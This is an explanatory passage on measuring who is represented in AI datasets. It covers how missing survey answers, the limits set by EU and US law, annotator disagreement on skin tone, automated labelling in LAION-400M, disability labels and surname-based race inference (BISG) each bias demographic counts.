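Dataset makers can avoid this confusion by storing "no", "prefer not to say", "skipped" and "never asked" as four different values. They should also report how many people fall under each. Hutiri and Hoag write that no information is missing from FHIBE's individual records, but any number of people could still have chosen "prefer not to say".

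### Why answers are missing

The harm from missing answers depends on why they are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases. Suppose a company knows the age of every contributor to a speech dataset and asks them whether they have a disability.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with the person | A server fault deletes a random 30% of the forms |
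| Missing at random | Whether an answer is missing depends only on things the company has recorded, such as age | Older people skip the question more often, but among people of the same age, disabled and non-disabled people skip it equally often |
| Missing not at random | Whether an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been, even among people who are alike in every recorded way | Disabled people of every age skip the question more often because they fear losing work |

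The same definitions in symbols use Y for the true answer, X for the recorded information and R = 1 for a person who answers:

- Missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)
- Missing at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)
- Missing not at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y once X is known

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the missing answers can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded information accounts for it.

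FHIBE's demographic data on its own workers is incomplete because vendors' employees could decline to give theirs. Crowdworkers who labelled the images had to answer. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, 50 of the 333 annotators gave no demographic information. Of the 79 people who checked the annotations, all vendors' employees, 50 gave none. If employees' decisions had nothing to do with their age, pronouns or ancestry, these answers are missing at random, given the type of job, but nobody can confirm that from the remaining answers.

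Answers to disability questions are especially likely to be missing not at random. People with epilepsy, for example, may leave the question blank because they are unsure who will see the form, whereas people with nothing to disclose risk nothing by ticking "no". Non-disabled people may also skip the question because they think it does not concern them, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

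### A 6% rate that could be 34%

Suppose the company asks its 1,000 contributors about disability, 700 answer, and 42 of those report a disability. The obvious figure to publish is 42 out of 700, or 6%.

The other 300 people could have any disability rate at all. If none of them is disabled, the total is 42 out of 1,000, or 4.2%. If all of them are, it is 342 out of 1,000, or 34.2%. In general:

share of all contributors = (share who answered × rate among them) + (share who did not answer × rate among them)

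Here that is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × q, or 4.2% + 0.3q, where q is the unknown rate among the 300.

| Disability rate among the 300 who did not answer | Rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2% |
| 6% | 6.0% |
| 12% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 19.2% |
| 100% | 34.2% |

The extremes are implausible, but the published rate could still be badly wrong. If disabled contributors were half as likely as others to answer, the true rate would be about 11.3%, nearly twice the published rate.

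The range from 4.2% to 34.2% is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the answers are missing. A larger dataset with the same response rate would not narrow it. The usual 95% confidence interval for 42 out of 700, roughly 4.2% to 7.8%, leaves out this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the people who answered were like those who did not. The wider range still assumes that everyone who answered told the truth.

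The same calculation works on published data. *CASPER* (2025) is a set of recorded conversations with 208 participants, of whom 67.79% (141 people) reported speaking US English and 14.42% (30 people) did not specify an accent. The share of US English speakers is therefore between 67.8% and 82.2%, and it is 79.2% among the people who specified an accent. All three figures support the claim that most of the speakers use US English. For a rare group, however, a 14-point gap could be several times the size of the group.

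### What weighting and imputation assume

*Weighting* makes the people who answered stand in for similar people who did not. Suppose the company splits its 1,000 contributors by age.

| Age (illustrative) | Contributors | Answered | Reported a disability | Rate among answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 500 | 20 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 40 or over | 400 | 200 | 22 | 11% | 2.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 42 | 6% | |

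The weight for each age group is the number of contributors in that group divided by the number who answered. Each answer from a younger person counts as 1.2 people, and each answer from an older person counts as 2. The estimated number of disabled contributors is 20 × 1.2 + 22 × 2 = 68, or 6.8%. The estimate rises because older people were more likely both to be disabled and to skip the question.

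*Imputation* fills in the missing answers. Using the same two rates, the company would expect 4 disabled people among the 100 younger contributors who did not answer and 22 among the 200 older ones. Adding these to the 42 reports again gives 68.

Both calculations assume that answers are missing at random given age. If disabled people within each age group are less likely to answer, 6.8% is still too low. Using more recorded information, such as region or occupation, makes the assumption more believable, but no test on the 700 answers can prove it. If the company drops the assumption, the possible range is again 4.2% to 34.2%.

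The estimate also depends on how a company imputes missing answers. If it fills in the single most likely answer for each person, it will mark all 300 nonrespondents as not disabled, because most people in both age groups are not disabled. This gives an estimate of 4.2%, the lowest possible value. A better method, *multiple imputation*, is to draw each missing answer at random according to the estimated rates, repeat this many times and report how much the totals vary. That variation does not account for the possibility that the estimated rates are wrong for nonrespondents.

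Simple rules for filling in demographic data are easy to overlook. When Sony checked whether its annotators were diverse, it counted anyone who chose both "she" and "he", or neither, as half a person in each group. Someone who uses only "they" was therefore counted only in the "she" and "he" totals. If someone chose a world region but no subregion, Sony spread the count evenly over all the subregions. These rules are convenient for checking a target but poorly suited to describing who the annotators were.

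The best way to narrow the range is to get more answers. The company would learn more from a modest follow-up than from an elaborate model of the 700 answers it already has. Suppose it picks 100 of the 300 silent contributors at random, contacts them with a clearer promise of privacy, and gets an answer from every one. If 15 report a disability, q is about 15% and the overall estimate is 4.2% + 0.3 × 15%, or 8.7%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in which 100 people were picked, is roughly 6.6% to 10.8%. In practice some of the 100 will not answer, but the gap will still be smaller than before.

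### When the law allows the question

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health, and the regulation's introductory text treats information about disability as health data. Age and gender are not on the list, so a dataset's makers can record them on an ordinary legal basis.

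Explicit consent is the exception that best fits a questionnaire. Consent is valid only if people are free to refuse and can withdraw it later. Employers can't easily rely on consent from their own staff, who may not feel free to refuse. Article 9 also has an exception for research and statistics, which depends on further EU or national law and on safeguards for the people concerned.

Xiang and colleagues designed FHIBE's consent process to comply with the GDPR. Participants anywhere in the world can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then deletes their data and tries to substitute an image that matches on attributes such as pronouns, age group and ancestry. Xiang and colleagues do not list disability among these attributes, so the disability totals could change as people withdraw, and composition figures for this kind of dataset therefore need a date.

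Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed the data. The article does not oblige anyone to answer a question, and it does not cover collecting sensitive data merely to publish a description of who is in a dataset.

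In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission, under similar safeguards, to other AI systems and models and to the organisations that deploy them. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments behind the later start date for high-risk systems, and would move the permission to a new Article 4a. The Parliament and the Council can change a proposal before adopting it, so a developer outside the high-risk category should check the final wording before relying on the wider permission.

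The United States has no general federal law like Article 9, but it limits what employers may ask. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers employers with at least 15 workers, generally forbids asking applicants about disability before a conditional job offer. After the offer, an employer may ask only if it asks everyone entering the same type of job. Once someone starts work, the question must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

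Employers may invite people to voluntarily identify themselves as having a disability for affirmative action. Federal rules have required government contractors to extend this invitation on a standard form, though the Labor Department proposed dropping that requirement in July 2025. Employers must keep the answers separate from the application, so a company that trains hiring software on old applications will often have no disability field, or one that covers only people who chose to disclose. These limits apply to employers, so they do not stop a university from asking paid volunteers the same question for a research dataset.

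### Whether developers have to publish the answers

Two recent laws require developers to publicly describe their training data, but neither requires a breakdown by demographic group. One is the AI Act, under which providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers the kinds of data, their approximate size, their main sources and how the provider processed them. Providers could mention demographics in the space for languages and other relevant characteristics, but the template has no required field for each group's share.

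Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to people in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover details including the sources, the number and types of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. A developer can comply without saying which groups the people in its data belong to.

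## Labels assigned by looking: annotators and image classifiers

A developer can comply with both laws and still leave outsiders to work out who is in the data. If the data are photographs from the web, outsiders cannot ask the people in them, so they have to rely on perceived attributes. An annotator or a classifier can assign a label to any picture, even one that reveals little about the attribute.

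### Skin tone and the people who judge it

Early audits used hand labelling. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assigned skin types to the people in two collections of face photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They then built a set more balanced by skin type, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and tested three commercial gender classifiers on it. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

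Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because people in one racial category can look very different, and because racial categories vary between countries and change over time. A dermatologist assigned the final labels for the parliamentarians on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. That scale dates from the 1970s and was meant to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet treatment. It began with four types and later gained two darker ones. Three of the six types can apply to people seen as White, so the scale is coarse for everyone else. The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten tones. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, designed it to cover a wider range of skin.

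Annotators who use the Monk scale often disagree on the exact tone. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label the same 1,000 people. Their labels matched exactly 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.935. The alpha is high partly because the sample had 100 people from each of the ten tones. With that spread, annotators who put very light and very dark skin at opposite ends of the scale get a high alpha even if their labels often differ by one tone. A reader who saw only the alpha would put far too much trust in a count of people at a single tone, such as tone 6.

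Disagreement between annotators can also skew in one direction. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) collected five ratings per image from each of Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. Annotators in the same country agreed closely, but ratings differed systematically between countries. In a smaller test with professional photographers, for some pictures those in India tended to choose tones 3 to 5 and those in the United States tones 5 to 7. A team from one country can therefore agree well and still bias the whole count. The median of all 25 ratings was more accurate, falling within one tone of Monk's own label for 18 of 19 people. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual total of three.

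*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that label skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure, analysed disagreement between annotators and reported how many people had each tone. In the researchers' own experiment, annotators agreed more about photographs that showed a face than about close-ups of skin. The researchers suspect that seeing a face may prompt annotators to think about race, in which case the extra agreement would partly reflect a shared stereotype.

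Classifiers learn from such labels and add errors of their own. Matias and colleagues trained a classifier that chose the same skin tone as the annotators for 43% of their test photographs, and for 27% of those in FACET, a collection that other people had labelled. They also trained a version with photographs of the same people in both the training and the test data, to measure how much this overlap can inflate accuracy. That version averaged 90.5% across the ten tones on the overlapping test and 35.6% on people who were not in its training data. They used the main classifier to audit popular face collections, and found few people with tones 6 to 10 in any of them. Errors of one tone are unlikely to explain a shortage across five tones, but the classifier's estimate of the share of people with any single tone is unreliable.

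### How the LAION-400M audit produced its labels

Ten ratings per image would be out of the question for LAION-400M, the collection of captioned web images described earlier. Girrbach and colleagues instead used people only to check a sample and left the labelling to software. For gender, they worked in five steps:

1. A detection program drew boxes around people. Girrbach and colleagues set it to accept weak detections, because they preferred false boxes to missed people. In the 200 images that one person checked, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for someone.
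2. Three AI models that can answer questions about pictures voted on 3 million of the boxes. Each chose "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear".
3. Girrbach and colleagues kept 25,000 boxes for each label, almost all of them with unanimous votes. "Mixed" was so rare that they accepted two votes out of three for about a quarter of that group.
4. They trained a smaller and faster classifier on 80% of these boxes and held back 10% for testing.
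5. The classifier labelled all 199.9 million boxes that were large enough.

Girrbach and colleagues did more preparation for race and ethnicity. They searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and sampled a million boxes for each of seven groups: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group that the caption suggested. For example, someone in a picture captioned "India" could enter the training data as South Asian only if all three models labelled them South Asian. One in three of the boxes sampled for the Black group passed, but only 2.7% of those for the Latino group did. The final set had 25,000 boxes for each group and another 25,000 that all three models had labelled "unclear".

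The gender labels were about 42% men and 35% women, as reported earlier. The race and ethnicity classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear" and about 28% White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group.

### How far the accuracy figures reach

On the boxes held back for testing, the classifiers matched the models' agreed label 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% of the time for race or ethnicity. These figures may not hold for all of LAION-400M, because the test boxes were selected in the same way as the training boxes. In the gender vote, the three models did not agree on about 27% of the 3 million boxes. The classifier had to label boxes like these in LAION-400M, but the test included almost none of them.

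The Latino group shows how selecting only the boxes on which the models agreed can inflate a classifier's test results. It had far fewer agreed boxes than the Black group, yet its test results were among the best: the classifier found 91% of its members, and 92% of the boxes it labelled Latino were correct. Some of the rejected boxes will have shown other people, such as tourists in Mexico. Others will have shown Latino people whose appearance led at least one of the three models to label them differently. The faces that remained were probably easy to classify.

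The mix of labels also differs, with "unclear" making up one-eighth of the race and ethnicity test but more than half of the full collection. The classifier performed worst on this label. Of the test boxes it labeled "unclear", 24% showed someone whom the models had unanimously placed in a group. Correcting the published shares for such errors would require error rates measured on boxes drawn at random from the whole collection.

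The classifier did better on gender when tested on outside data. It matched human labels for 95% of the people in one collection and 90% in another. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that about a tenth of the human labels in the second collection are doubtful.

### What agreement with people can show

Girrbach and colleagues also asked two people to label 648 boxes, and compared their answers using Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

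κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. This correction for chance matters for a rare group, because both annotators leave most pictures unmarked and raw agreement is therefore nearly always high. In an invented example, two annotators search 1,000 photographs for wheelchair users. Each marks 20, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 980 photographs, or 98%. If each had marked 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 96.08%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49.

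For race and ethnicity, the average kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a human annotator and 0.654 between the two human annotators. With 648 boxes, chance could move either figure by about 0.04, so the difference is negligible. The classifier can replace one human annotator about as well as another person could.

That is a modest standard, because the two people often disagreed. They tended to disagree about White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and about East Asian and Southeast Asian people, the same groups that the classifier mixed up. A different pair of annotators could have produced noticeably different shares for these groups. Kappa might also be lower on a random sample. Girrbach and colleagues chose the 648 boxes to cover all the classifier's labels, and they think this raised agreement between the two people.

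Neither annotator labeled anyone a man whom the classifier had labeled a woman, or the reverse. They disagreed with the classifier about whether the picture showed the person's gender. The classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden, and in those cases the annotators chose "unclear".

### What to do with "unclear"

Boxes labeled White make up about 28% of all boxes, but at least 56% of those with a race or ethnicity label. The first figure is lower only because its total includes the "unclear" boxes. A report that gives only one figure, or omits the size of the "unclear" group, can make the same collection look mostly White or mostly non-White.

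Leaving out the "unclear" boxes means assuming that the people in them have the same mix as everyone else, and there are signs that they do not. In the test, the classifier wrongly labeled White people "unclear" more often than it did members of other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues think the true White share is even higher than they measured. But across the full collection, the classifier's scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, which may mean that it also labels Black people "unclear". If the analyst assumes nothing about the "unclear" boxes, the White share could be anywhere from 28% to 78% or more, by the same arithmetic as for unanswered questions.

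Many of these boxes show someone from behind, in shadow or far away, and even a better classifier could not recover a label from them. "Unclear" is the correct label for such pictures, and an audit of what a model can learn from the images should keep it as a separate category.

The list of labels also limits the results. Girrbach and colleagues used two gender labels because appearance rarely shows that someone is non-binary, and they acknowledge that this choice adds to the erasure of non-binary people from AI datasets. They drew up the seven race and ethnicity groups partly by hand and, for instance, moved Iran from South Asian to Middle Eastern. They did not label disability.

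### Disability: equipment shows, most conditions do not

Annotators can agree very well about disability equipment. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications*, collected 467 photographs of wheelchairs to test software that could help a self-driving car prepare for a passenger. Two annotators labeled 102 of the images. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 1.00 on whether someone was sitting in the chair and 0.86 on whether the chair was manual or powered, both well above the figure for race and ethnicity in LAION-400M. It was only 0.05 on how much of the chair was hidden from view. Every photograph showed a wheelchair, so the study did not measure how often annotators would overlook one in a crowd.

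Even perfectly accurate labels of visible equipment, such as wheelchairs, don't establish who has a disability. A patient without a disability may leave a hospital in a wheelchair after minor surgery. A woman with multiple sclerosis may use a wheelchair on some days and walk on others, and a photograph taken on a day when she walks won't show her disability. Depression, epilepsy, dyslexia and chronic pain are usually invisible in a picture.

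Researchers who work with images often leave out conditions that can't be seen. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) tested how 17 image generators depict disabled people, but it covered only visible impairments, which excluded cognitive and intellectual disabilities. Yet according to figures the paper cites, cognitive impairments are the most common kind among US adults, at 13.8%, followed by mobility impairments at 12.2%.

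In an invented example, a collection shows 1,000 people, 160 of whom are disabled, and equipment is visible for 12 of those 160. An annotator who spots all 12 and labels no non-disabled person as disabled has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 7.5%. The reported share would be 1.2% instead of 16%. More annotators or a better classifier would not change this, because the information is not in the pictures.

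Software may narrow the count further by detecting mainly the most familiar sign of disability. When Lichtenberg and colleagues prompted the image generators for a "disabled person", most of the results showed a wheelchair. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare the pictures with descriptions that mention disability. The two clusters of pictures dominated by wheelchairs scored 0.24 and 0.22, and no other cluster scored above 0.20. An auditor who searched a dataset with a tool like CLIP would probably find wheelchair users more easily than deaf people.

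Low resolution is another obstacle. LAION-400M's images are 256 pixels wide and high, and most of the people in them take up only a small part of the frame. In a full-length figure 100 pixels tall, each pixel covers about 1.7 centimetres, so a hearing aid would take up about two pixels. Girrbach and colleagues chose their 30-pixel minimum for gender labels, and a disability label would need a much higher one. They also tested whether the detection program missed people of some genders, ethnicities or skin tones more often than others, and found only small differences. They did not run the same test for people who use wheelchairs or crutches, whose outlines may be rarer in the program's training data.

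An AI model that describes pictures may guess at a disability that the picture does not show. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out a test for this in which a model describes the same person twice, once with a neutral instruction and once after being told that the person may have a particular disability. A second model reads both descriptions, without the picture, and judges whether the later one adds stereotypes or unwarranted assumptions.

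A sound set of labels describes what is visible, such as "wheelchair", "white cane" or "no equipment visible", and includes "cannot tell". Published figures should not present "no equipment visible" as "not disabled". Bogen's advice to take great care with characteristics that "resist observation" applies to most disabilities.

### The dispute over labelling people by appearance

Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge many of the objections to their own method. They note that misgendering people is harmful, that racial categories have no firm biological basis, and that attaching these categories to 200 million human figures can lead later researchers to treat them as facts. The software also learns the prejudices of the people and models that supplied its examples, and applies them to more figures than any group of annotators could label.

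A classifier that picks out people who look Middle Eastern in web images could also be used on footage from a street camera. Bogen lists closer surveillance of marginalised communities and human rights abuses among the risks of careless demographic measurement. A disability classifier would carry the same risks, and its output would be a guess about the health of recognisable people who never agreed to it.

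The argument for labelling people by appearance is that a collection like LAION-400M cannot otherwise be audited, because nobody can send a questionnaire to the people in it and captions often leave out who is in the picture. Bogen also warns that too much deference to privacy can get in the way of fighting discrimination. Using such labels, Girrbach and colleagues found that among images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the collection overall, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high. Models trained on the collection learn from these pairings even if nobody has measured them.

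A comparison like this can be valid despite a good deal of labelling error, provided the classifier makes similar mistakes in both sets of pictures. Here it may not, because it could rely partly on clothing or surroundings and so be more likely to label someone Middle Eastern in a photograph of armed conflict. Hand-labelling a few hundred of the crime-related images would help to show whether this happens.

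The reply is also stronger for some questions than for others. An auditor who only wants the overall shares does not need to label everyone. A random sample of 10,000 boxes would estimate the White share to within about one percentage point, apart from labelling errors. A varied panel of annotators could label the sample and then delete the individual labels. Even the finding about crime words needs only a few thousand hand-labelled pictures. But Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether bias in the data predicts bias in models, using more than 2,000 words that each appear at least 100 times. Doing that by hand would require labelling more than 200,000 images, so automatic labels are hard to replace for this test.

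Restricting access reduces the risk of misuse but does not remove it. Girrbach and colleagues release the gender and race labels, and the classifiers, only to people who request them and accept terms that forbid surveillance and profiling. They publish the boxes openly, along with a computer-written description of each person. Some of those descriptions identify the person as a woman, so part of the restricted information is public.

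## Inferring groups from names, addresses and other records

Records of loans, hospital visits or published papers rarely include photographs to label, but they do include names and often addresses, which analysts use to predict each person's group. In the United States, the usual method for race and ethnicity is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). A federal regulator used it in a case over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

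### How a surname and a place give a probability

BISG relies on two Census Bureau tables. One gives the racial and ethnic mix of people with each common surname. The other counts the members of each group in every area, down to a single block. For someone with surname s who lives in place g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst calculates the product for every group, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1. The last term is the share of all the group's members who live in that place. It is easy to confuse with the group's share of the place's residents. Using that share instead would count each group's national size twice, because the surname table already reflects it.

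| Illustrative numbers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group's members who live in the place | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| Product divided by the total (0.0018) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Judging by surname alone, the person is more likely to belong to group A than to group B. But members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live in this place, so including location makes B the more likely group.

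Multiplying the two terms is valid only if surname and place of residence are independent within each group. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing Census data problems in race imputation*, describe cases where this assumption fails. Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and may live in different areas, but the tables treat them all as Asian. People named Santos may be mostly Hispanic in one area and mostly Brazilian in another, and the census classes Brazilian Americans as non-Hispanic White.

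### Adding probabilities or choosing a group

Suppose a dataset contains 300 people with this surname from this place.

| Rule (illustrative numbers) | Group A | Group B | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the probabilities | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Assign each person to the likelier group | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Assign a person only if a probability exceeds 80% | 0 | 0 | 300 |

If the probabilities are right, the true number of A members will usually be between about 84 and 116. The second rule removes all of them, along with any other group whose members are outnumbered by other people with the same surnames in the same places, as is usual for small groups without distinctive surnames.

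Researchers still use that rule. *Trends in medical debt in the United States*, a study of credit reports, assigned each borrower to the most probable group and cited concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for BISG in support. Concordance is the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member, so it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Halving everyone's probability of being Hispanic would not change it, even though a Hispanic total made by adding those probabilities would fall by half.

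A high threshold creates a different problem by leaving many people unclassified. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, tested thresholds on about 17 million US mortgage applications that included self-reported race. The public files omit surnames, so they predicted race from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract alone. As the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the unclassified share rose from 6.5% to 63%. The people still classified lived in tracts where nearly everyone belongs to one group, so a count of Black applicants at that threshold omits those who live in mixed neighbourhoods.

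Labels can produce correct group totals and still be too inaccurate for comparing groups. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 and 70. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. Labelling everyone by their neighbourhood's majority still gives 100 people in each group, but changes the approval rates to 100% and 0%. Weighting each applicant by their probability of belonging to each group recovers the true rates here, because the lender treats everyone in a neighbourhood the same. In the mortgage data, White applicants generally had higher approval rates than their Black and Hispanic neighbours. Weighting therefore understated the gap, while assigning groups by a probability threshold overstated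 it.

### Names and people missing from the tables

Imai and colleagues checked BISG against the voter files of six Southern states, where most voters had reported their race. One-fifth of Asian voters lived in blocks where the 2010 census had counted no Asian residents, compared with about 1% of White voters in blocks with no White residents. These mismatches occur because people move and the census contains errors. When the census count for a group is zero, BISG multiplies that group's probability by zero, so it cannot classify anyone on a block with no recorded Asian residents as Asian, whatever their surname.

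The "fully Bayesian" version of BISG treats the census count as an imperfect measurement. To each group's count for the block, it adds 1 plus the number of other people in the file whom the model currently places in that group. In an invented example with five groups and a block where the census counted 50 White residents and nobody else, the starting probability that a resident is Hispanic rises from 0 to 1/55. If a resident's surname is 500 times as common among Hispanic people as among White people, the final probability is about 91%, ignoring the other three groups, compared with 0% under standard BISG.

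The Census Bureau's surname lists also have gaps, because they include only surnames shared by at least 100 people, which cover about 90% of the population. Among the voters, 14% of Asian people had surnames missing from the lists, compared with 7% of White people and 3% of Black people. Imai and colleagues filled some of the gaps with first, middle and last names from the voter files. Together with the new treatment of census counts, this raised classification accuracy by about 14% on average across the five groups, and by as much as 26% for Asian voters.

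Common BISG software gives an unlisted surname the racial mix of the whole country, which can distort estimates for a dataset with a different mix. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* examined this default in a database of scientific papers, where 18.75% of the articles had a first author whose surname was unlisted. Asian people make up a far larger share of authors in the database than of the US population, so the default undercounts them and overcounts Black and Hispanic authors.

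Listed names carry a similar risk because the people in a reference table are almost never the people in the dataset, as Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) point out in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. Women are 56% of the American Sociological Association but 83% of its section on sex and gender. A table of names drawn from the whole association would probably undercount women in that section, because a member named Leslie is more likely to be a woman in the section than in the association as a whole.

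### Who gets the wrong label

Lockhart and colleagues emailed a survey to people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication. They received 19,924 responses, a response rate of 14%, and compared them with the labels that software gave the same names. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but for 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was wrong for every non-binary author because it can only output "male" or "female". A clearly masculine name and a clearly feminine name in Chinese characters can both become "Zhang, Wei" in the Latin alphabet. This removes the information about gender, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem for Chinese names.

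Dropping uncertain cases does not improve estimates of a dataset's composition. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* compared three gender-inference tools and found that confidence thresholds disproportionately exclude people from Asian countries.

For race and ethnicity, the best of the four tools Lockhart and colleagues tested was wrong for 14% of people, even though the researchers counted any partial match as correct. It mislabelled fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African authors. Black and White Americans share many names because of the history of slavery, which makes it harder to tell them apart by name. Because so many people did not respond, the overall rates may not hold for all authors, but response bias is unlikely to explain such large differences between groups.

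The survey also asked about disability. The gender tool mislabelled disabled authors more often than others, partly because more of them were non-binary. Even among cisgender authors (those who are not transgender), it was 60% more likely to mislabel disabled authors. Counts based on first names would therefore be less reliable for disabled women than for women in general.

Marriage causes another uneven error. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. The test used voter files from the same six states, covering more than 38 million voters.

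| Self-reported group | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Most married women in the United States take their husband's surname, so the surname of an Asian woman with a White husband often suggests that she is White. North Carolina's old voter files allowed a direct test of this problem because they show the surnames women had before changing them. Among Asian women who shared the surname of a partner of another race, the method correctly identified 13.5% from their current surname and 40.1% from their earlier one. For Hispanic women, the figures were 10.9% and 50.6%.

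These women also differ from others in their group in ways that bias averages. Dasanaike gives the bias in a probability-weighted average for a group's women as

m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ)δ / (m·aₘ + (1 − m)·aₒ)

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The average probability that the method gives to their true group is aₘ for these women and aₒ for the rest, and δ is the rest's average minus these women's average for the quantity being studied. If m is 20%, aₘ is 10%, aₒ is 60% and δ is 10 percentage points, the estimated average for the group is off by 1.6 points. Asian women marry men of another race more often in states with few Asian residents, so the bias grows as the group shrinks. For the share of Asian women who register as Democrats, the predicted error is 0.9 points in California and between 3.0 and 4.1 points in Montana, Wyoming, Maine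 and West Virginia.

Labels are even less accurate for some small groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which over 80% of people who reported being American Indian or Alaska Native had a different label in existing datasets. Those labels came from several methods, including imputation.

### Language models as guessers

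Language models can help with surnames missing from the census table. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) convert surnames into embeddings and train a model on the table to predict race from the embeddings. An unlisted surname then gets its own probabilities instead of the national racial distribution, and the rest of BISG stays the same.

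An analyst can also ask a language model which group a name suggests, an attractive option in countries without a surname table. Dasanaike notes that surnames taken at marriage cause errors in this method just as they do in BISG. In Lebanon the error comes from the address instead, because women keep their surname at marriage but move to their husband's local voting register. Among Lebanese women registered under a different religious sect from their own, a method that combined name and locality identified the sect correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 52.0% for surnames alone. A language model that sees only names should avoid the address problem, though the 52.0% figure comes from a surname table, not a language model.

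A person's writing can give a language model much more information than a name or address, such as their dialect or mentions of a school or festival. But the model may also rely on stereotypes, and the analyst has no table to inspect. Its estimates are usable as probabilities only if, for example, about 700 of every thousand people it rates "70% likely" belong to the group. Checking this requires self-reports from some of the people in the dataset. Disability is also easy to misjudge from writing, since someone who writes every week about wheelchair repairs may be a wheelchair user, a user's parent or a mechanic.

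### Bounds from combining two datasets

Kallus and colleagues take a more cautious approach. They start from two datasets that share a variable such as place, one with outcomes but no group labels and the other with group labels but no outcomes. They then calculate every result compatible with both datasets, rather than guessing each person's group.

This can show how far cleaning a dataset might have changed its composition. Suppose a town sends 100 recordings to a speech project, a separate register shows that 30 of the speakers belong to group B, and a quality filter keeps 60 recordings. If p is the group's share of the speakers and q is the share of recordings that the filter keeps, the share of all recordings that are both from B and kept lies between

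max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

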